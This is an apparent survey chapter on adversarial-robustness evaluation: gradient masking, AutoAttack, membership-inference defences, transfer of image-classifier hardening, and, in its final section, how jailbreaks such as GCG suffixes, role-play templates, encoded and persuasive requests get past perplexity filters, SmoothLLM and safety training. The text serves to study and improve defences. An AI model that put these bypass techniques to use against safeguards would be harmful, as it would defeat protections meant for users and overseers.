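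Comparing average success rates can also hide the problem. Two attacks may each succeed on 40% of pictures but on different ones, and the pictures where only the gradient-free attack succeeds are the ones to investigate.

### A gradient-free attack in the standard test

A checklist depends on the skill and honesty of the people using it, who are often testing their own defence. Croce and Hein found that evaluations could be wrong even when researchers had tried to follow the 2019 advice, so they built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are gradient attacks, one with the usual loss and one with the ratio loss. The third also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per picture. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

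They ran the suite on 49 published classifiers that involved no randomness. It produced a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13. Square Attack alone would have lowered the reported figure for 17, which makes it a useful check on published claims, though the gradient attack with the ratio loss lowered the figure for 45.

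In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then used AutoAttack to run a public leaderboard. They also automated one of the warning signs, so the program issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Xiao and colleagues' defence, the last in the table above, prompted this rule. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. Restarting the random search 30 times instead of running it once lowered accuracy to 7.4%, so AutoAttack's figure had still overstated the defence's robustness by more than a factor of two.

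The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation each time they classify a picture. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test is reliable for these models, and that most such defences only hinder gradient attacks. Excluding them makes the rankings more trustworthy, but AutoAttack's good record therefore comes largely from defences that are less prone to gradient masking, so a designer who adds rounding or randomness can't rely on AutoAttack alone.

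Some accepted entries have also needed correcting. An April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists a defence that scored 71.3% under AutoAttack but 64.2% once testers added adversarial examples made for the model it was built on. Another fell from 75.3% to 73.1%, below the top entry's 73.7%, when testers used a smooth function to compute its gradients.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard tool, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely adopted framework in its area, although the newest defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard date from 2024. Researchers don't always run all of AutoAttack. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the search for the smallest change and cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, but kept Square Attack. This made the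 measured accuracies about half a percentage point too high.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose replacing AutoAttack with sets of attacks that measure accuracy at every noise limit instead of one. They have good reason to, since changing the limit for Euclidean noise moved 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers by at least five places in the ranking. With 12,000 queries per picture, their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 new classifiers for Euclidean noise and on 10 of 13 for pixel noise. But their attacks all use gradients, and many of their classifiers came from RobustBench, which excludes the defences most likely to mask gradients. We can therefore learn little from these results about how the new sets would do against such defences, and it would be sensible to keep a random search alongside them.

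Gradient masking is still a problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and rebuild each picture before classifying it. Against one of them, an attack that replaced the gradient with random noise did about as well as the original attack, so the gradient gave the attacker almost no useful information. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

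### Hiding confidence scores doesn't hide the data

The same mistake occurs in privacy. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This alone can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the data also learns that they had cancer.

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data when the confidence score is high. The MemGuard defence alters the scores to confuse such attacks but never changes the label the model predicts. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls this confidence masking, by analogy with gradient masking.

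The attack does not use the model's confidence scores. It adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the model still gives the correct label. Training records tend to lie further from the boundary between categories, so their labels survive more noise. The count therefore replaces the confidence score that MemGuard has hidden.

An even cheaper attack asks for one label and guesses "member" if it is correct. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack, because it exploits the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. If half the tested records are members, the attack is right with probability

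$$\tfrac12\,\text{acc}_{\text{train}}+\tfrac12\,(1-\text{acc}_{\text{test}})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(\text{acc}_{\text{train}}-\text{acc}_{\text{test}})$$

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for four sets of records. Guessing at random would score 50%.

| Training data | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Noise attack on labels, MemGuard | Gap attack, MemGuard |
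|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays (Texas) | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 73.9 |
| Shopping histories (Purchase) | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 67.1 |
| Places visited (Location) | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 | 72.1 |
| Census records (Adult) | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

MemGuard reduced the confidence attack to chance in all four cases but had no effect on the attacks that use labels, because it leaves every label unchanged. Testers can use the gap attack, which needs only a single label, as a simple check. If an attack that uses all the scores does worse than the gap attack, the defence has disrupted the stronger attack without removing the information. MemGuard's designers missed this because they tuned their attacks on models without MemGuard.

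The noise attack needs less access than the confidence attack but more queries. It used 10,000 per record here, which would cost about a dollar at the price Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote. They trained the models on small sets of at most 10,000 records, which encourages memorisation, so the success rates would probably be lower for models trained on more data. This doesn't affect the comparison between the attacks, since all of them were tested on the same models.

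A second defence, adversarial regularisation, trains the model against a confidence attack. It brought that attack to within 3 percentage points of chance, but attacks on labels still did significantly better. The defence kept the label attacks from gaining more than about 3 points over the gap attack, so it gave some protection, though much less than the confidence attack's result suggested.

Two defences worked, both by making the model depend less on individual records. Strong regularisation penalises large parameters, which discourages memorisation. Differentially private training limits each record's influence and adds noise. Both defences lowered accuracy considerably when the model learned from the private data alone. Differentially private training reduced the leak with little loss of accuracy when the model had first been trained on non-private data.

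## Do image classifiers hardened against optimised noise resist simple changes?

Adversarial training on optimised pixel noise usually makes a classifier more robust to random noise and many kinds of blur. It does little against rotations and shifts, and it can make fog and low contrast more damaging. How much it seems to help also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for successful attacks and how large a change the attacker may make.

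### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker rotate each picture by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size. This allowed shifts of 3 pixels in each direction for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories. They compared three ways of finding a damaging combination:

- The gradient attack took 200 steps, following the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the two offsets.
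- Grid search tried 31 angles with five offsets in each direction, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each picture.
- The "worst of ten" attack tried ten random combinations and kept the most damaging one.

Only the gradient attack needs the model's parameters. The table shows the percentage of pictures each classifier got right.

| Classifier | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient attack | Grid search |
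|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 98.7 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 81.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 80.2 | 58.3 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

On MNIST, noise training made the classifier much more vulnerable, nearly all of it to shifts. It lowered accuracy against shifts alone from 89.8% to 34.1% but left accuracy against rotations alone at about 71%. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 6.0%, which is still very low. Engstrom and colleagues did not test a noise-trained classifier on ImageNet.

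A tester using the gradient attack would have reached the opposite conclusion on both collections. Under that attack, noise training helped slightly on MNIST and roughly halved accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack was also surprisingly weak. On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, its 200 steps did about as much damage as a single random rotation and shift.

The gradient attack also failed on classifiers with no defence, so gradient masking by a defence was not the cause. As the angle changes, the loss rises and falls many times. A gradient attack climbs to the nearest peak and stops, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. On MNIST, the loss also had long flat stretches that gave the attack no direction to follow. With pixel noise, the loss has many peaks too, but they tend to be about equally high, so it matters less which one the attack reaches.

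Grid search avoids the problem by trying a good sample of the combinations, which is practical with three numbers but not with the thousands in pixel noise.

Rotating a picture also pushes its corners out of the frame, so some of the errors might have come from missing information. To check, Engstrom and colleagues put the pictures on a larger black background, so nothing was cut off, and trained new classifiers on them. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

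Training on rotations and shifts worked much better than training on noise. Applying one random rotation and shift to each training picture raised accuracy under grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised that accuracy only to 32.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues then generated ten random versions of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long, but accuracy under grid search rose to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, without reducing accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures.

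They also tried classifying several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each input and taking the most common answer. Together with training on the worst of ten versions, this reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The best ImageNet classifier trained on single random rotations and shifts scored 34%. The gain from voting is less certain than the gain from training, because the copies are random and an attacker who resubmits a picture may get a different answer.

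### How the size of the attack changes the result

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested a wider range of attacks on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. Three types added noise: pixel noise, Euclidean noise and concentrated noise. A fourth altered the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, and a fifth warped the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Each type came in six or seven sizes, each double the one before, for a total of 32 attacks. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against each type at a range of sizes, then ran the attacks on them.

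Training on Euclidean noise worked somewhat better than training on pixel noise, giving slightly lower accuracy against pixel noise but higher accuracy against every other type. Training on warping gave poor protection against other types. When Kang and colleagues trained on larger warps, accuracy generally improved against large warps but fell against all four other types.

The attacker in these tests had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, chosen at random. This is harder than making it give any wrong answer, so the classifiers look more robust than they would in Engstrom and colleagues' test.

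*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a second paper from the same group, shows how the choice of distortion size can reverse a conclusion. A classifier trained on Euclidean noise seemed to resist small warps well, but the protection disappeared when the warps were large.

Very small and very large attacks tell a tester little about a defence. At the smallest warp, a classifier trained on warping got 85.9% of pictures right, close to the 86.7% a standard classifier got with no attack, so a tester who chose that size might conclude that the defence stops the attack. At the largest JPEG size, even the best classifier trained on that attack got only 1.1% right, and a tester might conclude that no defence stops it.

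Kang and colleagues therefore used six sizes of each attack and compared each classifier with specialists. For attack A and classifier M, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the accuracy of M against the attack at size εₖ, and ATA is the best accuracy that a classifier trained on the same type of attack reached at that size. A score of 100 means that M did as well as the best classifiers trained on that type of attack.

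The table shows the scores of classifiers trained with increasing amounts of pixel noise. The last column gives the average score against six types of attack not used in their training: concentrated noise, warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Score against pixel noise | Average score against six other attacks |
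|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Pixel noise, 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| Pixel noise, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Pixel noise, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Pixel noise, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Pixel noise, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean noise, best setting | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training with noise of up to 4/255 tripled the average score against the other attacks. Beyond 8/255, that score fell while the score against pixel noise kept rising. A developer who tested only on pixel noise would therefore have chosen 16/255 and given up some protection against the other attacks.

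Even the classifier trained at 32/255 scored more than twice as high against the other attacks as the standard one. In relative terms, its average score was 25% lower than that of the classifier trained at 4/255, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 16% lower. The lower accuracy on unaltered pictures probably explains some of the drop in the average score.

The average also obscures differences between attacks. Concentrated noise and JPEG changes are fairly similar to the noise used in training. Training on Euclidean noise also substantially improved scores against snow, warping and Gabor noise, but not against fog.

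### Random noise, blur, fog and contrast

Everyday corruptions show the same pattern. The CIFAR-10-C test set contains CIFAR-10 pictures altered by noise, blur, fog, lower contrast and similar changes at five levels of severity. The changes are not designed to fool a particular classifier. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained classifier on this set. It did better than a standard classifier on every kind of noise and many kinds of blur, but worse on fog and contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the noise-trained classifier's accuracy was 55.29%, compared with 85.66% for the standard one.

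Training on random noise instead of optimised noise had similar effects. Ford and colleagues (2019) linked adversarial examples to errors under random noise, and simple geometry shows why the two might go together. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near a picture, at Euclidean distance d. Random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then causes an error only if its component towards the boundary exceeds d. The error rate μ is

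$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

If random noise with σ = 0.1 gives an error rate of 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away from the original picture. The noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy picture. Random noise usually misses that error because it can go in so many other directions, but an optimised attack searches for the direction that leads to it.

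The formula also explains why training against optimised noise helps against random noise. If training doubles the distance to the decision boundary to 0.47, the error rate falls from 1% to about two in a million. Real boundaries curve, so real gains may be much smaller. The containment argument doesn't guarantee this transfer, because random noise with a length of 5.5 lies far outside the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5.

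To explain the results on fog and contrast, Yin and colleagues looked at frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, like the shading of a sky, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like grain. Yin and colleagues added a single wave U of fixed strength v to each picture X, giving

$$\tilde X=X\pm vU$$

and repeated this for every frequency. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained one was much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. When they added random noise made only of the lowest frequencies, the standard classifier had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one.

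They then measured how much of each corruption's energy was at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here C(X) is the corrupted picture and H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Noise training tended to help most with corruptions that scored high on this measure and to make things worse for those that scored low.

Contrast scores low because lowering it changes a picture mostly at low frequencies. Reducing the contrast to a fraction c moves every pixel value towards the average m, so a picture X becomes m + c(X − m). The change is −(1 − c)(X − m), which is a faded negative of the picture, and most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies.

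Yin and colleagues also tested the explanation without noise training. They filtered a classifier's input so that only low frequencies got through, which forced the classifier to rely on them. It did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast, just as noise-trained classifiers do. This is good evidence that relying on low frequencies causes at least part of the pattern.

But frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and it became more robust to low-frequency waves. Yet it was less accurate in fog than the standard classifier, scoring 46.3% against 74.3% in the densest fog and 90.9% against 96.1% in the lightest. One possible reason is that fog also makes objects fainter, while training on noise of any frequency teaches a classifier to ignore faint patterns.

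In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its training data and architecture as well as its training method. Noise training therefore may not shift every model's sensitivity in the same way.

Sensitivity to particular frequencies also lets an attacker fool a classifier with very little effort. Yin and colleagues found single wave patterns that raised error rates on ImageNet above 90% while leaving the pictures recognisable. An attacker who knows such a pattern can add it to any picture and needs only one query, whereas black-box searches for small adversarial noise take thousands.

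### Training on simple changes directly

*Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang), a Microsoft study, tested 24 simple transformations in five groups: geometric changes, random noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and weather. For each picture and transformation, the attacker tried 50 random settings and kept the most damaging one. A standard ImageNet classifier got 68.4% of unaltered pictures right but averaged 21.4% across the 24 attacks. Coarse random noise, which covers small blocks of the picture, cut accuracy to as low as 0.1%.

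Sehwag and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each transformation by applying it at random to the training pictures. The table shows the change in accuracy against other transformations, in percentage points, averaged over each group. Entries on the diagonal leave out the transformation used in training.

| Trained on one transformation from | Geometric | Noise | Blur | Brightness and contrast | Weather |
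|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | +10 | +2 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | +6 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| Blur | −1 | +3 | +8 | −6 | 0 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Weather | −2 | +2 | −1 | −3 | +9 |

Training on one transformation improved resistance to others in the same group, but its average effect on other groups was −0.25 points. Noise and blur training helped each other but reduced resistance to changes in brightness and contrast, which is consistent with Yin and colleagues' explanation. On an easier version of ImageNet with ten categories, the average effect on other groups was +2.3 points, so tests on small datasets may make transfer look better than it is.

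A single classifier trained on all 24 transformations did much better. Its average accuracy rose to 50.0% against the attacks and to 71.8% on unaltered pictures. The training took little compute because it used one random transformation per picture instead of searching for the worst.

Engstrom and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding random rotations and shifts to training barely helped on ImageNet. The results differ partly because their standard classifier had already trained on random crops, which have much the same effect as shifts. Its accuracy under grid search was 31.4% with the crops and 16.5% without them. Sehwag and colleagues started from classifiers trained without random changes, which left more room for improvement. They also used a weaker attack, which tried 50 random settings of one transformation, while Engstrom and colleagues' attack tried 775 combinations of rotation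 and shift.

Training on simple changes did not make classifiers resistant to optimised noise. On the ten-category version, the classifier trained on all 24 transformations got no pictures right against pixel noise of 2/255. When Sehwag and colleagues added optimised noise to the training mix, accuracy against that noise rose to 64%, and resistance to the simple transformations fell by only 1% to 5%. They did not test a classifier trained on optimised noise alone, so their study doesn't show how much that training would have helped against the 24 transformations.

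### What larger models changed

Most of the results so far come from networks that researchers now consider small. In Kang and colleagues' tests, training a large network on about a billion pictures raised its average score against unseen attacks only from 13.4 to 19.0, well below what noise training achieved. In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a new version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with newer models and eight attacks, including snow, warping, pixelation, and overlaid polygons whose colours the attacker chooses.

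The table gives plain accuracies on the full ImageNet collection, so its averages can't be compared with the earlier scores. ResNet-50 is an older network often used as a baseline, and the ConvNeXt models are newer designs. DINOv2 is a large model trained on unlabelled images.

| Model | Unaltered | Pixel noise, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Snow | Coloured polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
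| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on pixel noise | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Euclidean noise | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on pixel noise | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no noise training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2, no noise training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 | 46.2 |

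Noise training still helped on average, raising ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 22 points. DINOv2 had the highest average without noise training, and ConvNeXt-V2-large reached 19.2% even though pixel noise fooled it on every picture. A model therefore doesn't need to resist optimised noise to resist other attacks.

Noise training and large-scale pretraining also protected against different changes. The noise-trained ConvNeXt did better than DINOv2 on snow but far worse on coloured polygons. These models differ in size, design and training data, so the table can't show which difference mattered most. Two generations of ConvNeXt are more closely matched, with 198 million parameters each. The second, which added pretraining without labels and a new normalisation layer, averaged 19.1%, compared with 10.6% for the first.

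On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined noise training at 4/255 with PixMix, which mixes other patterns into the training pictures. Adding PixMix raised average accuracy against the unforeseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone averaged only 15.0% against the unforeseen attacks.

Some of these attacks look like everyday damage, but a gradient search adjusts details such as the intensity of each snowflake to do the most harm. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran versions without the search, and these were much less harmful. A model's performance against the unoptimised versions tracked its performance on everyday corruptions, whereas its performance against the optimised versions looked more like resistance to optimised noise. So the amount of optimisation matters as well as the attack family. A model that copes with ordinary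 snow may fail against optimised snow, and noise training may help more with optimised snow than with ordinary snow.

### Weaknesses that hardened models share

Noise training can also affect how easily attackers reuse an attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, considered an attacker who can't query the private target model, and instead optimises noise on a public model and then submits the altered picture to the target. They used pixel noise of up to 4/255 and counted only pictures that all the compared models had originally classified correctly.

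Among standard classifiers, an ordinary gradient attack fooled the model it was built on every time but fooled three others only 2.8% of the time on average. Among four noise-trained classifiers, attacks fooled the model they were built on 14% to 42% of the time and the others 5.8% of the time. Noise training therefore made models much harder to fool with attacks built on them, but a larger share of the successful attacks also fooled other models. For each noise-trained target, attacks built on other models were on average 12% to 23% as successful as attacks built on the target itself.

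The problem was much worse for purifiers, which try to clean a picture before a classifier sees it. Wang and colleagues tested eight, including blurring, JPEG compression and several that use diffusion models, which are image generators that work by removing noise. An attack that ignored the purifiers succeeded between 5% and 33% of the time. An attack built through a fast diffusion purifier succeeded against the eight others between 58% and 96% of the time, and took 2.3 minutes per picture.

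All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which the attacker also had. This must have made the attack easier, but it can't be the whole explanation. Against DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, an attack built through another diffusion purifier succeeded 63.6% of the time, while one built through a simple blur and the same classifier succeeded only 7.4% of the time. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fairly describes these results but is too strong for the noise-trained classifiers.

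Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They kept the language part fixed and swapped the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers the language part can use. Direct attacks produced wrong answers 35.0% of the time with a standard encoder, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% with three noise-trained encoders.

Attacks built on the standard encoder succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against the noise-trained ones. Attacks built on one noise-trained encoder succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time against another. In one case, an attack built on a different noise-trained encoder succeeded 11.6% of the time, nearly as often as a direct attack on the same target, at 12.8%. A company that hardens its encoder with a published method may therefore gain little from keeping the encoder secret, because attackers can develop their noise on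 a public noise-trained encoder.

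## Do language-model safeguards that stop optimised prompts stop plain ones?

Attacks such as GCG, which adds an optimised string to a harmful request, tend to produce text that no person would write. Early defences for language models often relied on this, because a program can detect or disrupt such text without understanding the request. These defences stopped nearly all of GCG's strings but were much less effective against requests in ordinary English. Later safeguards that judge the content of a request and its answer have worked better.

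The containment argument doesn't apply here because GCG's perturbation set doesn't include reworded requests. A model that resisted every possible suffix might still comply with a reworded request. No one could test every suffix anyway, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

### Rejecting improbable text

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity (PPL) measures how improbable the model finds a whole text:

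$$\log \text{PPL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1/100, the prompt's perplexity is 100. GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the target model, not their meaning, so its suffixes are usually gibberish with very high perplexity. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this filter with five small open-weight models. Without it, GCG's success rate ranged from 4% to 96%. The filter caught at least 99% of the attack prompts on every model.

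They also tried a version that checks each run of ten tokens separately, because a long prompt can dilute a short suffix. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 100 and 20 suffix tokens have a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then

$$100^{0.8}\times 10{,}000^{0.2}\approx 251$$

which an ordinary prompt could easily reach. A ten-token window inside the suffix still shows 10,000.

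Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so every one of those requests passed. This was reasonable, since the filter was meant to catch suffixes and the model's own training was supposed to handle direct requests. But the filter therefore adds no protection against someone who asks in normal English.

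The whole-prompt version of the filter also rejected about 6% of a set of harmless instructions, and the windowed version rejected about 9%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and predicts that the filter will work only on attacks that people can't read.

Even optimised prompts can be readable. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a gradient attack that produces suffixes with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts, so the suffixes were more predictable to a language model. A perplexity filter would have had to reject more than 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

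Newer detectors can find some of these fluent suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, track how uncertain the model is about each next token and flag shifts in that uncertainty. They tested the detector on 1,012 attacks from five optimisation methods and on 1,012 harmless prompts selected to control for perplexity. It beat the best windowed perplexity filter on all six models, and 79.6% of its alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the filters. But a plain request has no suffix for this detector to find.

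### Changing the prompt and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, exploited a different weakness of optimised suffixes, which often stop working if a few of their characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A separate check counts the harmful responses. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

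Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on the open-weight model Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. When the defence used more than six copies of the prompt with random character replacements, the success rate fell below 1% on both models. With only two copies, it fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

The vote explains both the strength of this defence and its weakness. If each altered copy produces a harmful response independently with probability p, then with ten copies the attack succeeds with probability

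$$\sum_{t=6}^{10}\binom{10}{t}p^t(1-p)^{10-t}$$

If a fragile suffix works on 20% of the altered copies (p = 0.2), the vote returns a harmful response about 0.6% of the time. But a language model, like a person, can read a sentence with a few typing errors. If a fluent request still works on 90% of the copies, the figure rises to 99.8%.

SmoothLLM takes about four seconds per prompt, while GCG, the attack it targets, needs at least an hour and a half to optimise one suffix. But the random changes make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Altering 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues recovered most of this kind of loss with a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no attack.

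*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, tested these defences against several kinds of attack. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Vicuna.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 80 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Requests rewritten by a language model (PAIR) | 69 | 69 | 55 | 0 |
| Hand-written template | 90 | 90 | 73 | 1 |
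| Hand-written template plus random search | 89 | 88 | 68 | 24 |

The perplexity filter had no effect on the hand-written template, which anyone can copy, and SmoothLLM had only a modest effect. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains. Because it checks content, it nearly eliminated successful attacks by the template and PAIR, though it was less effective against GCG than the other two defences were.

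Vicuna is an easy target. The same template failed completely on the other three models in the benchmark, even without a defence, so its 90% on Vicuna is weak evidence about better-protected models. The benchmark also reused prompts that had worked on the undefended model, so an attacker who adapted to each defence might have done better.

Some protection carries over to fluent attacks. *JailbreakBench* concludes that the perplexity filter works only against GCG, yet in its results the filter cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 71% to 17%. In Robey and colleagues' comparison across four models, PAIR's average success rate fell from 53% to 36% with the filter and to 21% with SmoothLLM. GCG's fell from 24% to below 1% with either defence, so the protection was much weaker against fluent attacks.

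Persuasive requests were harder to stop. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) used a fine-tuned language model to reword 50 harmful requests with 40 techniques people use to persuade each other, such as appeals to logic or authority. The paper left out perplexity filters because the reworded requests were fluent, but tested the three kinds of random change that SmoothLLM uses. The attack's success rate on Llama 2 stayed at 92% with each of them. On GPT-4 it fell from 92% to between 80% and 86%.

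Asking another model to rephrase the prompt worked better, reducing the attack's success rate to 34% on Llama 2 and 60% on GPT-4. These rates are the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded within 400 attempts.

The same paper compares persuasion with GCG under a smaller limit of three rounds. Persuasion succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama 2 and 88% of those to GPT-4, while GCG succeeded on 16% and 0% respectively. Persuasion failed on every request to two Claude models, so fluent requests don't defeat every safeguard.

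### Why safety training leaves gaps

Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM miss plain requests because they target features that plain requests lack. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offer an explanation that also covers models trained to refuse. Developers train a language model on a wide variety of text, then on a much smaller set of safety examples. The model can therefore handle many kinds of input that the safety examples don't cover, such as encoded text and unusual formats. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

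They describe a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that these two aims conflict.

To test these ideas, they tried 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on those OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their safety testing. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered.

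| Type of attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3 | 0 |
| Popular role-play template | 75 | 0 |
| Encoded request | 34 | 38 |
| Request among unrelated instructions | 44 | 47 |
| Most successful combination of simple techniques | 94 | 84 |
| Any of the 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

None of these attacks needed access to the model's parameters. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

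Claude's results on role-play show how narrow safety training can be. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play setting, which suggests it had partly learned to reject the setting rather than the harm. A perplexity filter similarly rejects strange text whether or not it is dangerous.

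A more capable model can be vulnerable to more attacks. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't interpret the encoded requests, so it rarely gave harmful answers to them. GPT-4 could, and it answered about a third. Wei and colleagues conclude that a safeguard needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a filter can't flag a request that only the model can decode.

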